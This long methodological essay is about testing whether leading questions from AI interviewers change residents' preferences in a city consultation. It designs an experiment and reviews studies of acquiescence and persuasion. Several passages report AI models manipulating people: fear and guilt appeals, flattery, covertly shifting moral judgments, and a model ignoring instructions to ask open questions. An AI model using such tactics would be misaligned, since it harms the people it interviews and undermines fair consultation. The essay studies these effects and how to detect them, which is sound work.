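In a stronger design, chance decides who hears a leading question. The city picks a point early in the interview and writes several versions of the same turn:

| Direction | Milder version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the park | "Would a park be better for the street than a garage?" | "A park would be so much nicer than a garage, wouldn't it?" |
| Neutral | "How would you compare a park and a garage for the lot?" | |
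| Toward the garage | "Would a garage be better for the street than a park?" | "A garage would be so much handier than a park, wouldn't it?" |

Every version mentions both options. If only the leading versions mentioned a park, the city couldn't tell whether residents responded to the leading wording or to the idea of a park. The software picks a version at random for each resident, regardless of what she has said so far. A platform that can ask scripted questions word for word, such as AInterviewer, is well suited to this.

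Next, raters score how strongly each question leads, for example from 0 to 4, and in which direction. They do this without knowing the reply or the later ratings. A judge scores the same questions. The team can then check whether the versions with higher scores produced larger shifts.

The position of the random turn matters because raters should take context into account. "A park would be so much nicer" is less of a push if the resident has just said the same thing herself, so raters may give it a lower score in her transcript. The score would then depend partly on her opinion, which is the problem with ordinary transcripts. Placing the turn before residents have said much about their views reduces this risk, as does giving each wording a single score averaged over all the transcripts in which it appears.

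The number of wordings matters as much as the number of residents. With the five versions in the table, even 5,000 interviews would give only five average shifts to compare with five scores, and one unusually effective phrase could determine the result. A better test would use several dozen wordings across a range of local issues and show each to fewer people.

The measured shift can also include the effect of the model's later turns. After "A park would be so much nicer than a garage, wouldn't it?" a resident may talk more about parks, and the model will probably follow up on what she says. Including those follow-ups is fine if the city wants to know the total effect of starting a conversation that way. To measure the effect of the question alone, the city would have to script the later turns too or take the second rating immediately.

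Randomization also doesn't make the scores random. Wordings that raters consider strongly leading may be longer or more vivid than the others, and the vividness could be what shifts residents' preferences. The experiment can show that the wordings caused the shifts and that the scores predict them, which is enough for predictive validity, but it can't show that residents responded to the same feature as the raters.

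Some residents will hear questions designed to influence them, so the city should tell them this afterward, as Frantzi and colleagues did when they disclosed their system prompts to participants. It should also leave these interviews out when it decides what to do with the lot.

### The regression

The team can analyze all the residents together with one equation:

after = *b*0 + *b*1 × before + *b*2 × direction + *b*3 × direction × strength + error

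"Before" and "after" are a resident's two ratings of the park. Direction is 1 for a question that favors the park, −1 for one that favors the garage and 0 for a neutral one. Strength is the wording's average score from the raters minus the average for all leading wordings, so a leading question with an average score has a strength of 0.

The coefficient *b*2 is the shift that a typical leading question causes, and *b*3 is the additional shift for each point on the raters' scale. If *b*2 is 4 and *b*3 is 2, a typical leading question shifts residents by 4 points, one that scores a point higher shifts them by 6, and one that scores a point lower shifts them by 2.

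Both coefficients are necessary because *b*2 shows whether leading questions influence residents, and *b*3 shows whether the raters' scores predict the size of the shift. If *b*2 is clearly above zero and *b*3 is not, the raters' flags would be useful for separating leading questions from neutral ones, but their finer scores would add nothing.

Including the first rating in the equation accounts for regression to the mean and for chance differences between the groups at the start, and it makes the other estimates more precise. The margins of error should account for some residents having heard the same wording, for example through a random effect for each wording.

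The equation assumes that pushes toward the park and toward the garage work equally well, which may be wrong. Frantzi and colleagues found larger shifts when they told the model to defend the pro-feminist position than when they told it to defend the opposite one. With enough data, the team should therefore estimate *b*2 and *b*3 separately for each direction.

To see whether the judge's scores predict change as well as the raters' scores do, the team can put both sets on the same scale, rerun the regression with the judge's scores, and compare the two values of *b*3. A judge that agrees only moderately with the raters might still predict the shifts better, for example if it flags loaded paraphrases that they accept.

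### How rating error weakens the link

Even if leading questions do shift residents, errors in the ratings can make the link look weak. The usual formula for this is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the change)

Reliability here means the share of the variation in a score that comes from real differences rather than error. Ivey and colleagues found an alpha of 0.68 among their three raters, which is a reasonable starting point for the reliability of the ratings.

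Change scores are often less reliable than the ratings they come from, because subtracting one rating from another removes much of what is stable about a person but keeps the errors of both. If each rating has a reliability of 0.90, both have the same spread and they correlate at 0.75, the reliability of the difference is

(0.90 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.60

With a correlation of 0.85, it would be only 0.33. The more stable residents' preferences are, the harder it is to measure who changed.

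If the true correlation between how leading a question is and how much residents change is 0.30, the city can expect to observe

0.30 × √(0.68 × 0.60) = 0.30 × 0.64 = 0.19

With these reliabilities, the city needs about 210 residents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5 percent significance level. With perfect measurements, it would need about 85. A team that planned for 85 would miss the correlation more often than it found it, and might wrongly conclude that leading questions are harmless.

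Averaging several raters' scores helps. According to the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three raters who each have a reliability of 0.68 has a reliability of

3 × 0.68 / (1 + 2 × 0.68) = 0.86

The expected correlation then rises to about 0.22, and the required sample falls to about 165.

A team can also reverse the formula, dividing the observed 0.19 by 0.64 to recover the 0.30. The result estimates how well perfect ratings would predict a perfectly measured change. This helps a team decide whether leading questions matter, but the city has to work with the flags it has. The correction also widens the margin of error, so it can't make up for a study that was too small.

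Krippendorff's alpha only approximates the reliability that the formula requires. If one rater gives every question a higher score than the others do, alpha counts the difference as disagreement. But when every rater scores every question, this difference raises all the averages equally and doesn't weaken a correlation, so alpha underestimates the reliability that the formula requires.

Alpha can also overstate reliability. If all the raters miss the same loaded paraphrases, they agree with one another, so alpha includes their shared mistakes as real differences between questions. And if the raters have seen the replies, their errors may be related to the preference changes their ratings should predict. In that case the formula no longer applies, and the observed correlation can be higher than the true one.

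Ivey and colleagues' alpha of 0.68 comes from excerpts of ordinary AI-led interviews. The planned experiment deliberately mixes neutral, mildly leading and strongly leading questions, which are probably easier to tell apart. The city can use 0.68 to plan its sample, but should recalculate reliability from its own raters' scores before it corrects any results.

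## What studies show about leading questions and changed answers

No published study appears to have rated the questions in AI-led interviews and then tested whether the ratings predict changes in respondents' preferences. Several studies have done part of this. Ivey and colleagues counted leading questions but did not compare what respondents wanted before and after the interview. The Ohio State experiment compared people's opinions before and after an AI interview, and Rahman and colleagues compared people's values before and after conversations with a model, but neither team linked the changes to particular questions.

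The remaining evidence is indirect. The table orders it roughly by its distance from the missing study.

| Evidence | What researchers rated or varied | What they measured | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led surveys | Whether a chatbot asked people to confirm its coding | Whether people said yes | Nobody measured a change in preference |
| Persuasive chatbots | Tactics in the model's replies | Changes in belief, and actions | The model had instructions to persuade |
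| Experiments on survey wording | The wording of one question | Differences between groups' answers | There was no conversation |
| Expert reviews of survey questions | Flags for many kinds of problem | Skipped and inaccurate answers | The answers were mostly about facts |
| Interviews about an event | The type of question | Correct and incorrect details | Memories are not preferences |

The order is debatable. Persuasion experiments measure changes in belief, which makes them more relevant in that respect than research on AI-led surveys. But a model instructed to persuade people behaves differently from one instructed to find out what they think.

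### Asking people to confirm a summary

In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), Barari, Angbazo and colleagues surveyed 1,800 Americans on a chat platform. The questions covered the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and jobs. For one randomly chosen group, a chatbot based on GPT-3 sorted each open-ended answer into a category and asked the person whether the category was right. Afterward, three people sorted a sample of 100 answers to each question into the same categories.

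The table shows how often respondents accepted the chatbot's category, and how often most of the human coders agreed with it.

| Question | Respondents who said yes | Human coders who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is doing well | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Main occupation | 92% | 78% |

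Respondents said yes more than 90 percent of the time, both when the coders thought the chatbot was usually right and when they thought it was often wrong. Barari and colleagues attribute this gap between respondents and coders to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Respondents also chose "none of the above" less than 5 percent of the time, while the coders used it for 10 to 40 percent of answers.

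Another explanation is that respondents knew what they meant and the coders didn't. If someone types "the usual channel" and the chatbot guesses the right category, that person can confirm it, but a coder may have to code the answer as "none of the above". The experiment can't separate this explanation from acquiescence, because every confirmation question proposed the chatbot's best guess. A stronger test would have the chatbot propose a wrong category to a few randomly chosen people. If most of them still said yes, acquiescence would be the only plausible reason.

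The effect on the survey's totals was probably modest. Categories that were common in one version of the survey were usually common in the others, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.88. People who rejected a category often picked a related one, such as inflation instead of jobs. However, a correlation can be high even if one category gains ten points in every comparison, and a resident's own answer can be wrong even when the totals are accurate.

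If the city's interviewer turns "somewhere to sit" into "a quiet green space" and asks, "Is that right?", Barari and colleagues' results suggest that many residents would say yes, even if they only wanted a bench. The city's record would then be wrong, but the residents' preferences needn't have changed, and a survey a week later would find that they still want a bench. A study that measures only preference change would therefore miss this kind of harm.

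Another group in the experiment got requests for more detail instead of confirmation questions. Their answers became more specific and contained more reasons, but the words they added were not unusual compared with everyone else's. Counting words is a crude way to look for new ideas, but the result gives no sign that simple requests to elaborate gave people new ideas.

### Tactics in persuasive conversations

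In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India learn about public policies, investments or food supplements. Some read one-sided cards, while others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers told one version of Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They told the other not to deceive anyone and didn't mention these tactics. In the conversations about policy, a judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of the first version's replies and 8.8 percent of the second's. On policy, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people strengthened or reversed their views, offered to sign a petition or gave up money for the cause. On investments and on supplements,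 the manipulative version had a larger effect on one measure of belief, but the team hadn't validated its judge for those subjects and didn't count the tactics.

Results varied by tactic. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the model's direction, while speaking ill of other groups and sowing doubt were associated with more. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these results for the number of comparisons, and the model may have used fear mainly with people who were already resisting. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that eleven labeled tactics statistically accounted for 57 percent of the gap in sponsored choices between a persuasive shopping assistant and a subtler version. The model in that study also chose its tactics in response to each shopper, so the paper treats the figure as an association. These results give little reason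 to expect the number of people who change their minds to rise in proportion to the number of leading questions an interviewer asks.

### Survey wording and expert flags

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of wording because researchers randomly assign the versions. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe an example in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60 percent of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, while about 57 percent of another group agreed with the opposite statement.

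The two figures add up to 117 percent, so if the groups were alike, at least 17 percent of people would have agreed with whichever statement they heard. The experiment is therefore better evidence of acquiescence than the gap between respondents and coders in Barari and colleagues' survey. For Mill Street, it suggests that "Would you agree that a park is better than a garage?" could produce a majority for the park, and the reverse question a majority for the garage.

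The wording changed people's answers, which is enough to mislead a city that counts them, but the experiment doesn't show that it changed anyone's opinion. Nobody measured people's views beforehand or asked again later, and a person with no firm view of what causes crime may have found it easier to agree.

In *An Examination of Questionnaire Evaluation by Expert Reviewers* (2010), Kristen Olson tested whether experts can tell from reading a questionnaire which questions will work badly. Six experts rated questions from two surveys for which she had records of the correct answers. They disagreed widely, but their average rating identified questions that more people skipped and questions that more people answered inaccurately.

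This is encouraging for anyone who averages several raters' scores. It also shows that ratings can have some value even when agreement among raters is low.

Aaron Maitland and Stanley Presser have also compared methods of evaluating questions, in papers from 2016, 2018 and 2020. They judged the methods against how consistently people answered, what problems came up in ordinary interviews, and whether factual answers were correct. These measures suit a question about doctor visits, but a leading question about preferences could do well on most of them. "A park would be lovely, wouldn't it?" is easy to understand, few people would skip it, and a polite resident would give the same answer twice. Questions correctly flagged as leading could even show better data quality on these measures than questions that weren't flagged.

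Expert reviewers also look for many faults at once. A question may get a poor rating because it is long, vague or about something hard to remember, and any of these could explain why people answered it inaccurately. Evidence that overall ratings predict errors therefore doesn't show that flags for leading questions do. To test that, a study would have to analyze those flags separately and use an outcome that leading questions should affect, such as how much answers differ between two opposite wordings.

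### What children remembered

Memory researchers can measure accuracy directly because they can create an event and then check people's reports against it. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025), 78 children aged six to eight watched a short video of an adult and a child. Either ChatGPT or a university student then asked each child what had happened. An assistant read ChatGPT's questions aloud, so every child heard a human voice.

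The team classed a question as recommended if it was open, such as "Tell me about his hat", or began with a word like "what" or "when". It classed a question as not recommended if it was closed, repeated, too long or off the subject. The table gives the average number of details children reported per question.

| | Recommended questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct details | 1.58 | 0.97 |
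| Incorrect details | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Incorrect share of these details (calculated) | 10% | 11% |

Recommended questions produced more correct details, as Sun and colleagues had expected, but also more incorrect ones, which they had not expected. The last row suggests that this happened because children said more in reply to recommended questions, while about one detail in ten was wrong whether or not the question was a recommended one.

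The result gives little information about leading questions in particular, because the scheme has no separate category for suggestive questions. It would count both "Did he wear a hat?" and "He hit you, didn't he?" as closed questions, and most closed questions in the interviews were probably more like the first. The interviewers also chose their questions as they went along, so they may have turned to closed questions when a child had little left to say. That could explain part of the difference in correct details.

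A long interview may do more harm than a short one even if its questions are no worse. The students asked about 23 questions per interview and ChatGPT about 11. Children told the students more correct details in total, but the amounts were similar without repeats, 7.5 details for the students and 8.5 for ChatGPT. The students also collected more false details, 3.5 per interview compared with about 2 for ChatGPT, although the number per question did not differ significantly.

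Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer tested suggestion more directly in a classic experiment reported in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974). They showed 150 students a film of a car accident, then asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other and another 50 how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. They didn't ask the remaining 50 about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. There had been none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group that wasn't asked about speed.

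The verb in one question therefore affected answers to a different question a week later, without any pressure from the interviewer. A rater using a codebook based on grammatical form would not flag the earlier question, because "how fast" is an ordinary wh- question. A rater who looks for assumptions might flag it, but only after noticing that "smashed" implies a more severe collision than "hit".

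The film study doesn't show that a leading question about the lot would change what residents want a week later, because misremembering an event is different from changing a preference. Students who reported broken glass were wrong, since the film showed none. If a resident hears "Wouldn't some shade be nice?" and says a week later that she wants trees, there is no comparable record to check her answer against, and the question may have given her a real preference for them.

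The causes may also differ. The students could have confused an image the question evoked with something they saw. A resident can remember that the interviewer brought up shade and still be persuaded by the idea. A warning about where the idea came from might correct a false memory, but it wouldn't necessarily change the resident's mind, and perhaps it shouldn't.

### Pushes that people resist

Even in the broken-glass experiment, 34 of the 50 students who heard "smashed" gave the correct answer a week later. A city that discarded every answer to a leading question would throw away many that the question hadn't affected.

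Some people probably resist leading questions better than others. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions that had right and wrong answers, then discuss some of them with a model that argued for one answer. People who reported on a questionnaire that they enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted the model best. If the same holds for interviews, a leading question would affect some residents far more than others, and flagging the question wouldn't identify them.

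Resistance also depended on whether people found out the correct answer after each conversation. When they did, they went along with a consistently wrong model only 21 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for one that was always right. Without this feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the right one 38 percent. Jones and colleagues point out that such feedback is unavailable in many areas of life. Preferences are an extreme case, because nobody can tell a resident after the interview that the correct answer was the garage, so she has little chance to learn that the interviewer is one-sided.

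A resident may also not notice that a question has influenced her. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments did so for two weeks. People found this chatbot no more convincing than one that discussed something else, which didn't shift their judgments. So a city can't assume that residents would have complained if a question had influenced them.

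### Influence without a leading question

Flags can also fail when an interview changes people's answers without including any question that a rater would flag. Question order is the best-documented cause. In a 1948 survey that Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley describe in *The Current Status of American Public Opinion* (1950), about 37 percent of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the country to send back the news as they saw it. When the interviewer first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, the figure was about 73 percent.

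Neither question is leading. The first made people think about fairness, and many then applied the same rule to both countries. The 36-point difference is much larger than most effects of leading wording, so a codebook applied to one question at a time can miss the most important influence in an interview. In the Mill Street interviews, asking about the resident's mother before asking about the lot could favor a bench, while asking about parking problems first could favor a garage.

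Research on AI-led interviews hasn't settled how much leading questions change people's answers. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) describes a study in which people were interviewed before answering 25 questions about value-laden dilemmas. The paper acknowledges that the interview may have primed the answers, but because everyone was interviewed first, the data can't show whether it did.

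The choice of topics can have a similar effect. Rahman and colleagues instructed three models not to advocate any values, but people still shifted toward personal concerns. Nearly all of that shift came from values such as achievement and power, and all three models moved people in much the same direction. They suspect that the models raise some considerations more readily than others, although their experiment can't separate this from the effect of spending more time on the dilemma. They advise anyone eliciting values with a model to also measure those values before the conversation, or again after a delay.

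Their participants also reused words from their own model's messages when they wrote advice after the conversation. The share of their vocabulary that matched those messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher than the share that matched messages the same model had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. This makes it harder to apply a rule that exempts ideas the respondent raised herself, because a phrase like "green space" in her answer may have come from the interviewer two turns earlier.

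Facts can be persuasive too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that models changed attitudes most effectively when their prompts told them to provide information. Suppose a model interviewing residents says that the lot gets six hours of sun a day and then asks, "What would you like to see there?" The fact is true and the question is neutral, but if the model never mentions how many cars circle the block each evening, residents hear the case for only one option.

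The same experiments suggest that a shift in attitude may not bring a lasting change in what people do. In one, the information strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign a petition. A one-sided interviewer might therefore raise the park's rating without getting more people to volunteer to plant the trees.

Praise is another influence that many codebooks leave out. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. This is only an association, and the experiments used discussions of factual questions, but interviewers often praise answers. Ivey and colleagues' definition of a leading question doesn't cover praise, but the one in *SparkMe* does, because it includes any turn that "evaluates the interviewee's response".

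A codebook that flags everything that might influence a respondent may flag nearly every turn. For *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), researchers labeled 7,657 turns by language models in everyday conversations, using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. All but three turns contained at least one technique, and the most common, a logical appeal, appeared in 69 percent of turns. When a codebook flags nearly every turn, the number of flags mostly measures how long the interview was and can't predict whose preferences will change.

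Separate codes for leading questions, topic order, follow-ups and praise would work better than one broad code. Software can count most of the last three from the transcript. The team would also need to randomize topic order, because no rater can tell from one transcript how the resident would have answered if parking had come up first.

### Flags as a check on the interviewer

Flags could still be worth collecting even if they predict changes in preference poorly, because some questions are arguably improper whether or not they change anyone's preference. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation from the harm in its outcome, and hold that an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails.

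The argument applies less strongly to interviews, because a question like "Wouldn't some shade be nice?" hardly bypasses anyone's reasoning. A simpler objection is that an interviewer that argues for the park breaks the city's promise to give residents a fair hearing, even if every supporter of the garage ignores what it says. Residents who read the transcripts later would have good reason to distrust the result.

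Flags are also useful for checking whether a model follows its instructions. In Sun and colleagues' study, the prompt warned that leading questions produce inaccurate answers and asked for open questions whenever possible. ChatGPT still asked closed questions 63 percent of the time, and only one of its 435 questions met the team's definition of an open one. The students had the same instructions and did little better, with 58 percent closed questions. The model was GPT-3.5, and newer ones probably follow such instructions more closely. The team had to classify the questions to discover the problem, but it didn't need to know how they affected the children.

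Showing flags to the respondent may even reduce a model's influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that flags manipulative tactics during a conversation with a model. People who saw the flags moved 3.3 points toward the model's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people who didn't. After adjustment for the topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95 percent confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

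That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the interface flagged the right sentences, because notices about manipulation may make people suspicious of everything the model writes. A comparison with notices attached to random sentences would test this. Rahman and colleagues also describe research on biased writing assistants in which warnings did not reduce the assistants' influence. Perhaps a notice about a specific sentence helps more than a general warning, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

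In an elicitation interview, such notices could themselves bias answers. A resident who reads "This question may favor the park" might lean toward the garage to compensate, even if the question hadn't affected her. It is safer to test the interviewer on volunteers or simulated residents before the interviews begin, and use the flags to rewrite the prompt.

Even then, the interviewer may still be biased after the team revises the prompt until the judge finds no leading questions. The model may stop writing "wouldn't it?" but still ask three follow-ups about shade for every one about parking. The team should therefore have some checks that it doesn't use to revise the prompt, such as the balance of follow-ups, and ask a few people who favor the garage to read the final transcripts.
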